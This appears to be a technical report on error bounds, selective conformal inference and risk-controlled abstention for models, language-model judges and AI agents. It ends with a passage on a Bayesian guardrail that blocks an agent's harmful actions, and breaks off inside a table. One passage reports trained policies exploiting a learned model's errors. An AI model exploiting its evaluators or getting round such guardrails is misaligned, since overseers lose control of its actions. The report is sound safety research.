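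Selecting a winner reduces coverage more when the candidates are similar. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated 2,000 datasets at each of three levels of real difference between candidates and computed an ordinary 90% interval for the winner. The interval contained the winner's true value 0.85% of the time with no real differences, 78% with medium ones and 89% with large ones. When one candidate is far ahead, it wins almost every time, so chance has little influence on the choice.

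The simplest fix is to divide the allowed miss rate among the options, as with any set of bounds that must all hold at once. With ten options and a 95% target, each option needs a 99.5% bound, which is 57% larger than a 95% bound if the errors follow a bell curve. The chosen option's bound then holds at least 95% of the time, regardless of the selection rule.

This is still an average over good and bad choices. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, one candidate was better than all the others by four standard deviations of the noise. The widened intervals use the same correction:

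| Coverage of the winner's 90% interval | Ordinary | Widened |
|---|---|---|
| All datasets | 85.2% | 98.3% |
| The best candidate wins | 93.6% | 100% |
| Another candidate wins | 0% | 81.1% |

The figures imply that the wrong candidate won about 9% of the time. In those cases the user has a worse option and a less reliable interval for it. Neufeld and colleagues therefore argue for coverage that holds whichever candidate wins, but acknowledge that this can require intervals too wide to be useful. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) develops intervals of this kind for several winners at once.

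A simpler solution is for the system to choose a candidate using half of its data and estimate that candidate's value from the other half. An ordinary interval then has the right coverage whichever candidate wins, but it is about 41% wider than one computed from all the data, and the choice is less accurate.

### The false coverage rate

Someone who selects many cases may tolerate a few failed bounds among them. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, proposed measuring the false coverage rate (FCR), the expected share of selected cases whose intervals miss the true value, counted as zero if no cases are selected.

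To keep the FCR at or below q, their procedure gives each selected case an interval at this level, where m is the number of cases considered and R is the number selected:

1 − q · R/m

With q = 5%, selecting one case out of ten requires a 99.5% interval, and selecting five requires 97.5% intervals. Selecting all ten requires ordinary 95% intervals, because there is no selection to correct for.

The reason is easiest to see when R is fixed in advance. At this level, at most q · R of the m intervals miss on average. Even if the selection included all of these misses, they would make up on average at most a share q of the R selected cases.

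Controlling the FCR does not protect a system that handles one case at a time. Suppose the system acts on 10% of cases, and the bound fails in half of those. The FCR is then 5%, the chance that the system acts on a new case and the bound fails, although coverage among the cases acted on is only 50%. Jin and Ren (2024) point out in *Confidence on the Focal* that any bound with the right marginal coverage meets the FCR target in this setting.

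### Calibrating on the cases a system would select

Jin and Ren instead require the nominal coverage among selected cases. Ordinary split conformal prediction doesn't provide it, because a selected case no longer resembles a typical calibration case. Their method finds calibration cases that are comparable:

1. Run the selection rule on the new cases. Suppose it selects case j.
2. Swap j with a calibration case i, so that i counts as new and j as a calibration case, and run the rule again.
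3. Keep i if the rule now selects it. Repeat this for every calibration case.
4. Set the bound for j from the errors of the cases kept, using the usual quantile.

If the rule also uses the true values of the calibration cases, the developer has to repeat the swaps for each possible true value of j, because the actual value is unknown. The method is much simpler for a fixed rule such as "act if the predicted error is below 2", where the developer calibrates only on cases that pass the same rule. If too few calibration cases pass, the bound is infinite.

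The same idea works for choosing among ten options. A developer can record how much the system overestimated the chosen option in each past round and calibrate on those errors alone. This requires no outcomes for the rejected options, and 19 rounds are enough for a finite 95% bound. The rounds must be exchangeable, and the selection method must stay the same.

The problem can be large in drug discovery. Jin and Ren cite an earlier analysis of prediction sets with a nominal miss rate of 1%. More than 30% of the sets that contained only the label "active" were wrong, and these are the compounds a chemist would pursue. The overall miss rate can still be 1% if such compounds are rare.

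Selection can also raise coverage. Jin and Ren tested their method on 41,127 compounds screened for activity against HIV. With one method of scoring errors, ordinary conformal sets missed too often among the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and too rarely among those with the highest. Another scoring method reversed the pattern. A developer therefore can't assume that the most promising cases have poor coverage. Calibration on comparable cases gave valid coverage in both settings and produced smaller sets where the ordinary ones were too cautious.

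Later work extends these corrections to other kinds of selection. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) selects cases with informative prediction sets while limiting the FCR. For cases that arrive one by one, *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) considers the chance of a miss on a case the system selects, given everything that happened before.

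### Planning with a learned model of the world

An agent that plans with a learned model constantly selects among possible actions, preferring those with the best predicted outcomes. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't try its actions in the real environment. It learns a model from a fixed set of recorded experience and practises inside that model. If the model is too optimistic about some states or actions, training steers the agent toward them.

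Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong. For a state s and an action a, let d(s,a) be the distance between the model's prediction of the next state and the true distribution of next states. The penalty u must satisfy

d(s,a) ≤ u(s,a) for every state s and action a

In this report's terms, u is an error bound that never fails. The agent then trains on the reward r(s,a) − λu(s,a), and its true return is at least its penalized return in the model:

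true return ≥ expected total of [r(s,a) − λu(s,a)] inside the model

The return is the total reward, with each later step discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. The proof has three steps:

1. The gap between the return in the model and the true return is γ times a sum over the steps taken in the model. Each term compares the expected value of the next state under the model with its expected value under the real dynamics.
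2. That difference in value is at most c · d(s,a), where c depends on how large future rewards can be.
3. Since d is at most u, subtracting γ · c · u at every step covers the whole gap. This sets λ = γc.

A penalty that met the proof's requirements could be too large to use. If d is the total variation distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, c is the largest possible reward divided by 1−γ. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, λ is 99. A model error of 0.01 would then reduce the reward by 0.99, nearly the largest reward the agent could get in one step.

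In practice, Yu and colleagues based the penalty on the variance that the learned model predicts for its own outputs. They call this a heuristic and don't prove that it is at least as large as the error, so the lower bound on the return doesn't apply to the penalty they tested.

The agent subtracts the penalty from a reward, so ranking the errors correctly is not enough here. A smaller λ can correct for a penalty that overstates the error by the same factor everywhere, but not if the factor varies between actions.

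*Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses a probabilistic version of the condition. Its bound U limits the error in one step of estimating an action's value and must hold for all states and actions simultaneously with high probability, which is the strong kind of guarantee described in the first section. If the bound holds and training finds the best policy under the penalty, that policy's loss compared with the truly best policy is at most twice the discounted sum of U along the truly best policy's path. Loose bounds elsewhere don't increase this limit, so tightness matters most for the actions a good policy would take.

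### Testing penalties against the model's true errors

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether practical penalties track the model's errors. It compared six penalties on two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each penalty was computed from an ensemble, a group of networks trained to predict the same thing.

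In the first setting, they trained the models on one dataset and tested them on data collected by other policies. In the second, they looked for cases where an agent had exploited the model's errors. They trained policies inside the model without any penalty and kept the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then loaded each state and action from these policies into the real simulator and compared the true next state with the model's prediction.

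The table gives the Spearman correlation between each penalty and the squared error:

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other policies | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest difference between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
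| Largest predicted noise (used in MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

On HalfCheetah, the four better penalties ranked errors considerably worse when the policies exploited the model. On Hopper, they did about equally well in both settings. Lu and colleagues conclude from the HalfCheetah results that penalties need to get better at detecting the errors that arise in planning. That seems right, but part of the drop could have occurred because the exploiting policies visited states with a narrower range of uncertainties, which would lower the rank correlation of even a correct uncertainty.

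The lower bound on the return requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error, and these ranking tests don't show how often it was.

More recent evidence concerns decisions about people instead of robots. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined studies that use a predictive model to choose decisions. Of 55 such papers published in the journal *Management Science* in the past decade, all but two also used a model to estimate how much those decisions improve on current practice.

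Bastani and colleagues built a simulation of assigning refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieved. The usual method still estimated gains of about 60%. Published estimates from the same kind of method on real refugee data range from 22% to 75%.

Splitting the data solves the problem of choosing among ten noisy averages, but it doesn't reliably solve this one. Many models pull their estimates toward a default value where data are scarce. Two models trained on separate halves of the data tend to make the same mistake there, so the second may not reveal a bad choice based on the first. Bastani and colleagues show that this can happen even if the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past cases. Past cases reflect past decisions, and the new policy may choose exactly the decisions for which the model is wrong.

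Bastani and colleagues prefer a test that doesn't require predicting what would have happened. If past assignments were random, the tester can look only at the people whose actual city matches the one the new policy would have chosen, and weight them by how unlikely that match was. The results are noisy, because with 50 equally likely cities only one record in 50 is usable. The simulation doesn't show that refugee matching fails in reality. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the original research teams produced estimates that don't depend on a model, which did establish gains.

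### Molecules unlike the training data

Coverage can also fail without any selection if the inputs change. Srivastava and Kassetty (2026), in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, tested this with molecules whose scaffolds, the ring systems and links that form their core, did not appear in the training data. Their main task was to predict lipophilicity with 90% intervals. They kept the trained model and the test molecules the same and changed only the calibration set, repeating the experiment 18 times:

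| Calibration molecules | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolds shared with the training data | 84.1% | 2.67 |
| Scaffolds absent from the training data | 90.4% | 3.08 |

The model was more accurate on familiar scaffolds, so calibrating on them produced intervals too narrow for new ones. Widening the intervals by 15% restored coverage, but finding that width required measurements of 428 molecules with new scaffolds. A chemist starting on a new family of compounds may not have such measurements yet.

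A second task, predicting whether a molecule can cross from the blood into the brain, did not show this failure, and coverage was above 90% with either calibration set. Part of the excess came from a rule that added a label to every empty prediction set, but coverage with the familiar scaffolds was still 94.5% without that rule. A change in the inputs can therefore make a bound loose instead of invalid, and a developer can't tell which has happened without labelled cases from the new population.

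On lipophilicity, Srivastava and Kassetty found that interval width was only weakly related to a molecule's novelty, defined as one minus its similarity to the closest training molecule. The rank correlation was 0.18. Width had a higher rank correlation, 0.31, with local label variance, which is how much the measured values differed among the molecule's ten most similar training molecules. After accounting for local label variance, the correlation with novelty fell to 0.07.

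The model thus gave wide intervals mainly where similar training molecules had different values. Some of those differences are measurement noise, and some are real effects of small changes in structure. Srivastava and Kassetty caution that the data aren't enough to separate the two.

The width also ranked the errors poorly on lipophilicity, with a correlation of only 0.16, compared with 0.22 for novelty alone. For crossing into the brain, the width ranked errors much better than novelty did, with a correlation of 0.38 compared with 0.04. The width for that property is effectively the disagreement between the models in an ensemble. The new scaffolds may not be the main reason for the low correlation on lipophilicity, since Hirschfeld and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 for another method on the same property.

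With such a weak ranking, caution can be costly. Srivastava and Kassetty simulated choosing 124 molecules for laboratory tests, where a hit was a molecule with high lipophilicity and 22% of all candidates were hits:

| Way of choosing | Hits among the chosen molecules |
|---|---|
| Highest predictions | 61.5% |
| Highest predictions, after removing the 20% with the widest intervals | 59.1% |
| Highest lower limits of the intervals | 44.4% |

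Like the penalty in MOPO, choosing by the lower limit favours options that look good even under a pessimistic estimate. Here it did far worse than ignoring the uncertainty, because the goal was to find as many hits as possible, and a molecule with a high prediction and a wide interval was often still a good choice. A pessimistic estimate makes more sense when one large overestimate would do serious harm.

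Error limits can also fail when selection is combined with unfamiliar inputs. In a further test, Srivastava and Kassetty selected likely hits with a conformal method meant to keep the expected share of wrong selections at or below 20%. The share was 30% when they calibrated the method on familiar scaffolds. Calibrating on unfamiliar ones reduced it to 17%, but the lists averaged 16 molecules instead of 45, and a third of the runs selected nothing.

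### Scores that rank backwards

Rejecting cases by a weak ranking still helps a little, but using a backwards ranking is worse than rejecting at random. In an earlier example, the bound equaled 20 minus the error, for errors from 1 to 10. A system that rejects the five cases with the largest bounds keeps the errors from 6 to 10, which average 8. Rejecting five at random would leave an expected average of 5.5.

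In *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, Lee and Kang (2026) found backwards rankings in common scores for detecting unfamiliar images. Such detectors compare each new image with a reference set of known images, so the score depends on the reference set. Lee and Kang redrew the reference set 200 times and computed the standard deviation of a simple detector's score for each image. This standard deviation, which they call verdict instability, measures how reproducible the score is, not whether the detector or the classifier is right.

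On two standard image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine of eleven common scores correlated negatively with instability. Lee and Kang then simulated abstaining on the highest-scoring images, keeping between 50% and 100% of all images. The middle columns below compare the average instability of the remaining images with the average under random abstention. The last column gives the area under the risk–coverage curve, calculated from the classifier's mistakes instead of instability, and lower is better.

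| Score used to abstain | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Skin images | Mistakes on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of distances to reference images | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% | 0.076 |
| Low confidence in the top class | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% | 0.019 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the known classes | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% | 0.045 |
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.059 |

Abstaining by Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the known images vary in each direction, left scores that were less reproducible than those left by random abstention on all three datasets. But it was better than random at avoiding the classifier's mistakes. Abstaining by the spread of distances gave the best results on instability but did worse than random on mistakes. A comparison with random abstention is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which error the score is supposed to rank.

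The effect of abstaining on low confidence can also change direction between datasets. It increased instability on the two standard collections but reduced it on the skin images. Lee and Kang attribute the difference to the very unequal numbers of reference images per class in the skin data. Instability is low for classes with many reference images, and the classifier's confidence also depends on how common a class is.

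Lee and Kang derive a formula that estimates the direction for instability from the reference set, so a tester can check it without labels. The formula correctly predicted whether abstention would be better or worse than random in all 15 combinations of five scores and three datasets. Checking the direction for realized errors requires labelled cases from the new conditions. If the true rank correlation is 0.16, as on lipophilicity, a tester needs a little over 300 labelled cases for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero.

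## How should a bound decide when a system abstains?

A system that can abstain needs a rule for turning each bound into a decision. Under an absolute rule, the system acts whenever the bound U(x) is at or below a fixed tolerance. Under a budget rule, it sends the k cases with the largest bounds to a human reviewer, where k is fixed, and acts on the rest. The absolute rule needs the bound to be valid and roughly the right size, but the budget rule only needs it to rank cases well.

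Suppose that in the ten-case example from the first section, errors up to 6 are harmless and reviewers have time for three cases:

| Bound | Cases accepted at a tolerance of 6 | Accepted errors above 6 | Errors sent to review on a budget of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 8, 9, 10 |
| A, multiplied by 0.26 | 5 | 0 | 8, 9, 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | no basis for choosing |
| C | 10 | 4 | 8, 9, 10 |

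Six of the ten errors are within the tolerance of 6, so an ideal absolute rule would accept those six cases. The system accepts only one case with A's raw bounds and five with the scaled bounds. B's constant bound of 9.5 is valid and about as tight as a constant can be, but it is above the tolerance, so the system abstains on every case. C's bounds are all 5 or less, so the system accepts every case, including those with errors of 7, 8, 9 and 10.

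Under the budget rule, A and C select the same three cases for review, and the scale of the bounds makes no difference. Selecting cases with B is no better than selecting them at random.

A budget fixes how many cases people review, but it doesn't limit the error in the cases the system acts on. After the three reviews, the system still acts on the case with an error of 7. If every error tripled, reviewers would still see three cases, and the system would act on errors of up to 21.

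Under an absolute rule, a valid bound limits the error only as a share of all cases. Failures can still be common among the cases the system acts on, as explained in the previous section.

Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, makes a similar point about classifiers that act when their prediction set contains exactly one label and otherwise defer. Two such classifiers could both have 90% coverage if one acts on every case and is wrong in 10% of them, and the other acts on 20% of cases and is wrong in half of those. Zwart recommends setting the thresholds on one set of cases, then measuring the acceptance rate and the error rate on another.

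### Turning a ranking into a guarantee

Users often want a limit on the error rate among the cases the system acts on. Calibration can provide one even if the score has no meaningful scale and only ranks the cases. The developer chooses a target error rate r, such as 10%, and an acceptable chance δ, such as 5%, of exceeding it. An "error" here can be a wrong answer or a numerical error above the tolerance. The procedure has five steps:

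1. Fix K candidate thresholds in advance.
2. Run the system on a calibration set, and record each case's score and whether the system was wrong.
3. For each threshold, count the m cases with scores at or below it, and the w errors among them.
4. Find the error rate u at which w or fewer errors in m cases would have probability δ/K. This is an upper confidence limit on the error rate among accepted cases.
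5. Use the largest threshold for which u is at most r. If there is none, abstain on every case.

Step 4 is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. It applies because the number of errors among the accepted calibration cases is binomial when the threshold is fixed in advance, since those cases are then independent draws from the cases the system would accept in use.

Suppose a threshold accepts 100 calibration cases and four of them are errors. If it is the only candidate threshold, the upper limit on its error rate is 8.9%, which meets a 10% target. With 20 candidates, the limit rises to 12.9% and the threshold fails.

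Dividing δ by K is called a Bonferroni correction, and it applies to any set of bounds that must all hold at once. It is necessary here because searching for the largest threshold that passes favours limits that are too low by chance. With the correction, the guarantee holds for whichever threshold the developer uses.

This guarantee applies to the specific threshold in use. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets, and notes that the threshold-specific guarantee may suit a fixed system better.

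Even with no errors, a threshold needs a minimum number of accepted calibration cases to pass:

m ≥ ln(K/δ) / (−ln(1−r))

With r = 10% and δ = 5%, this gives 29 cases for one threshold, 57 for 20 and 160 for a million. The requirement grows slowly with K, but many systems don't have 160 accepted cases with known truth, and a single error among them raises the requirement.

The guarantee holds however poor the ranking is, but the acceptance rate depends on ranking quality. If the scores were random, the error rate would be the same at every threshold, and a system with a target below that rate would almost always abstain on everything.

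### Language model answers and judges

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of calibration to questions answered by language models. It computed the Clopper–Pearson limit at δ = 5% for each threshold on the model's uncertainty and chose the largest threshold whose limit met the target. With a 15% target, COIN kept 85% of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. That was 36 percentage points more than conformal alignment, an earlier method that limits the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted.

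COIN doesn't correct for the number of thresholds. Wang and colleagues argue that no correction is needed because they also require every smaller threshold to pass. Taken literally, their rule would never accept anything. The smallest useful threshold accepts a single calibration answer, and even if that answer is right, the upper limit on the error rate is 95%. The reported results must therefore come from a more lenient rule, perhaps the one they describe elsewhere, which takes the largest threshold that passes but doesn't have the stated guarantee.

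One of their results suggests that this matters. A trial scored zero if the error rate on the test answers exceeded the target. For a Vicuna model with a 25% target, switching from Clopper–Pearson to Hoeffding's looser limit raised the average share of correct answers kept from 79% to 92%. A looser limit can't lead the system to accept more answers, so the Clopper–Pearson average must have been lowered by trials that exceeded the target and scored zero. This implies that at least roughly 13% of trials did so, though chance variation in the test answers probably explains some of them.

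Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, directly measured the drawback of the correction. In their system, a language model judges whether another model's answer to a factual question is correct. If the judge is uncertain, it searches the web and judges again, and if it is still uncertain, it abstains. Each stage has its own threshold. The search for these thresholds covers every pair of uncertainty values from 1,000 calibration cases, up to a million pairs.

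The table shows the acceptance rate without and with the correction when Qwen3-8B both answered and judged the questions. The last row gives the judge's error rate if it never abstains.

| Target error rate | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% → 1% | 2% → 0% | 87% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| 15% | 91% → 64% | 24% → 0% | 100% → 93% | 49% → 0% |
| 20% | 100% → 93% | 82% → 5% | 100% → 100% | 74% → 30% |
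| 25% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 80% | 100% → 100% | 96% → 72% |
| Error rate without abstention | 16% | 22% | 12% | 24% |

Badshah and colleagues' claim that the correction barely lowers the acceptance rate on TriviaQA and PopQA holds only for error targets that require little or no abstention. On PopQA, the judge is wrong in 12% of cases if it accepts everything, so a 15% target is easy to meet. At a 10% target, which does require abstention, the correction cuts the acceptance rate from 87% to zero.

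Their main results use the uncorrected thresholds because the average error rate stayed at or below the target in every setting. But an average can't show that the error rate stays below the target for 95% of calibration sets, which the guarantee requires. Their better argument is that the correction is too pessimistic here, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, so a million pairs give far fewer than a million separate chances of a mistake.

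The correction causes fewer extra abstentions when there are few candidates. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a system with limits for five groups of science questions answered 48% of them with the correction and 58% without it, with error rates of 1.8% and 2.6%. In a test with 57 subjects, dropping the correction raised the violation rate from 0.6% to 14%, although the system answered fewer than 2% of the questions.

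### Paying less for the search

A developer can avoid most of the correction by choosing a threshold on one set of cases and testing only that threshold on another. The final test can then use the full δ, but each set is smaller.

*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on maths problems. Its system translates a language model's answers into formal statements and tries to prove them in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The system accepts a proved answer only if enough of the model's sampled answers could be translated and proved, and the proved answer is sufficiently more common than any unproved rival. The comparison used 125 combinations of thresholds, 151 calibration problems and a 15% target.

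With 125 combinations, the corrected test needs at least 49 accepted answers without an error. But with the first translation model, the system could prove an answer for only 28% of problems, or about 42 of the 151. The test therefore had almost no chance of passing, and it failed in all 20 random splits of the data. Choosing the thresholds on 76 separate problems lowers the minimum to 19 accepted answers, and this version passed in 12 of the 20 splits.

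A translation model specialized in proofs made a bigger difference, raising the share of problems with a proved answer to 79%. The corrected test then passed in 17 of the 20 splits, and the version with separate data passed in all 20. The system accepted about 48% of problems and was right on 98% of those. Still, the 15% target was undemanding, since the most common of the model's 32 answers was right 91% of the time with no abstention.

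How finely the thresholds are searched can also determine whether any setting passes. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) studied hospital alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm, 71% of which were false. Their system keeps an alarm, silences it or defers to a person. The target was for at most 5% of silenced alarms to be genuine. They tried 885 combinations of two thresholds, one on the probability that an alarm was genuine and one on signal quality.

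Syed and Yasaei chose a combination on one part of the data and confirmed it on another. With the full grid of 885 combinations, only 1 of 15 runs passed. When they also used the first part to decide how fine the grid should be, 8 runs passed. The grids chosen this way had between 3 and 59 candidates, and none of them used signal quality. A finer grid is more likely to contain a good threshold, but it requires a stricter correction, which can stop any threshold from passing.

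The developer can also avoid the correction by fixing the order of the thresholds in advance, then testing each in turn at the full δ and stopping at the first failure. This procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

Testing thresholds in the natural order, strictest first, usually fails at the first step because the strictest threshold accepts too few cases to pass. In Syed and Yasaei's experiments, testing stopped at that step in 15 of 18 runs. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) solves this by starting at a threshold that should accept enough cases, chosen without looking at the calibration data.

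Balaji tested this on scores that predict whether a language model's reasoning has led to the right answer. The tests used seven models on school maths problems, with only 67 to 158 calibration problems per model and δ = 10%. When the target error rate was three-quarters of each model's overall error rate, the average acceptance rate rose from 5% with the Bonferroni correction to 16% with the fixed order. The share of calibration sets for which at least one threshold passed rose from 10% to 28%.

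*I-CALM* (2026) describes a version of fixed-order testing with several starting points, which divides δ by the number of starts instead of the number of thresholds. A fixed order doesn't always help much. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), the corrected test passed in none of 300 calibration samples, and two tests, each with an order fixed in advance, passed in 23 and 22 of them.

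That paper also shows how easily developers can overestimate how much calibration data they have. Its dataset averages 4.74 answers per problem, but errors on the same problem have a correlation of 0.45, so each problem provides about as much evidence as 1.8 independent answers.

### When a threshold rarely passes

A system that abstains on everything meets the guarantee automatically, because it makes no errors. Balaji points out that this weakens the protection when a threshold does pass. If some threshold passes with probability P, the chance that a passing threshold is unsafe can be as high as δ/P. With δ = 10% and P = 10%, every threshold that passes could be unsafe without violating the guarantee.

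This has happened in simulations where the true error rates are known. In one of Balaji's settings, the corrected test passed for only 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of the thresholds that passed were unsafe. The excess was usually small, with a typical error rate of about 12% against a target of 11%. In another setting, the test passed for 56% of calibration sets, and only 0.3% of the passing thresholds were unsafe. A developer should therefore report how often the test is likely to pass, as well as the target and the confidence level.

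The limits on coverage from earlier sections apply to these thresholds too. Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on school maths to other kinds of questions. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of 45 comparisons where the new questions were harder than the target allowed for, and in none of the 27 where they were easier. Keeping the best-scoring of 32 generated answers also pushed the error rate 12% to 52% above the target in three of the four combinations of model and score whose answers passed often enough to measure.

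A target can also hold on average but fail for a group. Of the alarms that Syed and Yasaei's system silenced at the 5% target, 2.9% of those with all signals available were genuine, compared with 7.5% of those without a usable pulse signal.

### The cost of caution and the cost of error

To choose a target or a tolerance, the developer has to compare the harm from a wrong action with the cost of abstaining. Suppose a wrong action costs C and an abstention costs c. If the probability of an error is p, acting costs pC on average, so the system should act when

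p < c/C

If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the system should act only on cases with less than a 5% chance of error. This reasoning goes back to Chow's 1970 work on rejection rules.

Setting the target r to 5% would be more lenient than this, because the target limits the average error rate among accepted cases, while Chow's rule applies to each case. A system could meet a 5% average by accepting many easy cases along with some that have a 20% chance of error.

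The alarm data show how large the difference can be. With the grid of 885 combinations and all the calibration data used for both choosing and testing, the totals over 15 runs were:

| Target | False alarms silenced | Genuine alarms silenced | False alarms per genuine one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 4,070 | 105 | 39 |
| 10% | about 9,450 | 690 | 14 |
| Added by the looser target | about 5,380 | 585 | 9 |

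Going from the 5% target to the 10% target silences only nine more false alarms for each additional genuine one. The looser target is therefore worthwhile only if missing a genuine alarm does less harm than nine needless alarms, which seems unlikely for a rhythm that can be fatal. (Part of the increase comes from four runs in which nothing passed at 5%, so the system silenced no alarms.)

But caution can also do harm here, because monitors produce alarms faster than hospital staff can attend to them, and a cautious system leaves more false alarms on. When Syed and Yasaei chose thresholds by the observed error rate alone, without a confidence limit, the system silenced 83% of false alarms. With the limit and the correction, it silenced 38% using the full grid and 57% using a simpler grid of 59 thresholds. Dropping the limit was less safe, however, because the observed error rate on new alarms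 exceeded 5% in two-thirds of the runs. With the limit but not the correction, that rate exceeded 5% in 3 of the 14 runs where a threshold passed.

The same comparison applies to the ten-case example. If a review costs 1 and acting on an error above 6 costs k, the total costs under the absolute rule are 9 for the raw version of A, 5 for the scaled version, 10 for B and 4k for C. C's bounds, which are invalid, cost less than the raw version of A only if k is below 2.25, and less than the scaled version only if k is below 1.25.

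A valid but loose bound is better when errors are serious and there are too few data to shrink it safely. Suppose an excessive error is as bad as 100 reviews. Scaling A saves 0.4 reviews per case, so it is worthwhile only if it adds excessive errors in fewer than 0.4% of cases. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 750 fresh cases without such an error, so a developer with 50 test cases should keep the raw bound.

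The loose bound is also safer if conditions may change, as they did for the Canadian banks, because the errors can grow more before they exceed it.

This advice assumes that the system can still do something useful under the loose bound. With B, it abstains on every case, so the reviewers have as much work as they would without the system. (For an agent that acts over many steps, a single abstention can stop the whole task, a problem for the next section.)

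A system can start with a loose bound and tighten it later. The raw version of A sends to review every case that the scaled version would newly accept. If the reviewers record the true values, the system's errors on those cases can be calculated and used to test whether the smaller bounds are safe.

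## What happened when agents were held back by error bounds?

An agent that works alone has no reviewer to take over when a bound blocks one of its steps, so a loose bound can end its whole task. Several recent studies let an error bound block an agent's actions, then measured how much harm this prevented and how much work was lost.

### A bound on the probability of harm

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail for AI agents, a separate system that estimates the probability that a proposed action will do harm and blocks the action if the estimate crosses a threshold. The true probability depends on how the world works, which is unknown. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper bound on that probability.

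The guardrail starts with a list of theories about the world, one of which has to be true. Each theory assigns a probability to every possible observation and to harm from every action. Each theory also has a prior probability of being true, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior after every observation. The guardrail keeps every theory whose posterior is high enough and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them assigns to an action. As long as it keeps the true theory, this maximum can't be lower than the true probability of harm.

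The proof therefore has to show that the true theory's posterior, w, is unlikely to fall very low:

1. Let p be the probability that the true theory gave to the latest observation, and q the average probability over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. Bayes' rule multiplies w by p/q, so it multiplies 1/w by q/p.
2. Observations occur with probability p, so the expected value of q/p is the sum of q over the possible observations, which is at most 1. On average, 1/w therefore never rises.
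3. By Ville's inequality, from 1939, a positive quantity that never rises on average has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.
4. With probability at least 1−δ, w therefore never falls below δ times the true theory's prior.

A parameter α sets how many theories the guardrail keeps. In this paper the allowed miss rate is δ, not α. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined posterior can't exceed 1, so any theory with a posterior of at least α is kept. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1−δ the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step, and the bound holds for every action and every step simultaneously.

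Suppose four theories have posteriors of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and give an action harm probabilities of 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%:

| α | Theories kept | Bound on the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 10% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 60% |

The posterior-weighted average probability of harm is 5.6%. When α is large, the bound is lower than this average, even though it is meant to be cautious, because it excludes the improbable theories in which the action is dangerous.

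### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown payouts. Each of the ten arms has a known list of ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that pay, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have the same prior.

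If a reward exceeds a limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is the expected value of the best arm's average reward, about 4.1. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore the most dangerous, imitating a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, and the guardrail removes every arm whose estimated harm probability is above a threshold C. If the guardrail removes all ten arms, the episode ends.

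The comparison included a second bound, which uses only the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. Its proof requires independent observations from a fixed source, and the bandit violates this because the agent changes its choices as it learns. Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrails gave these results:

| Harm estimate | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability, normally unknown | Near zero at low C, many at C = 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
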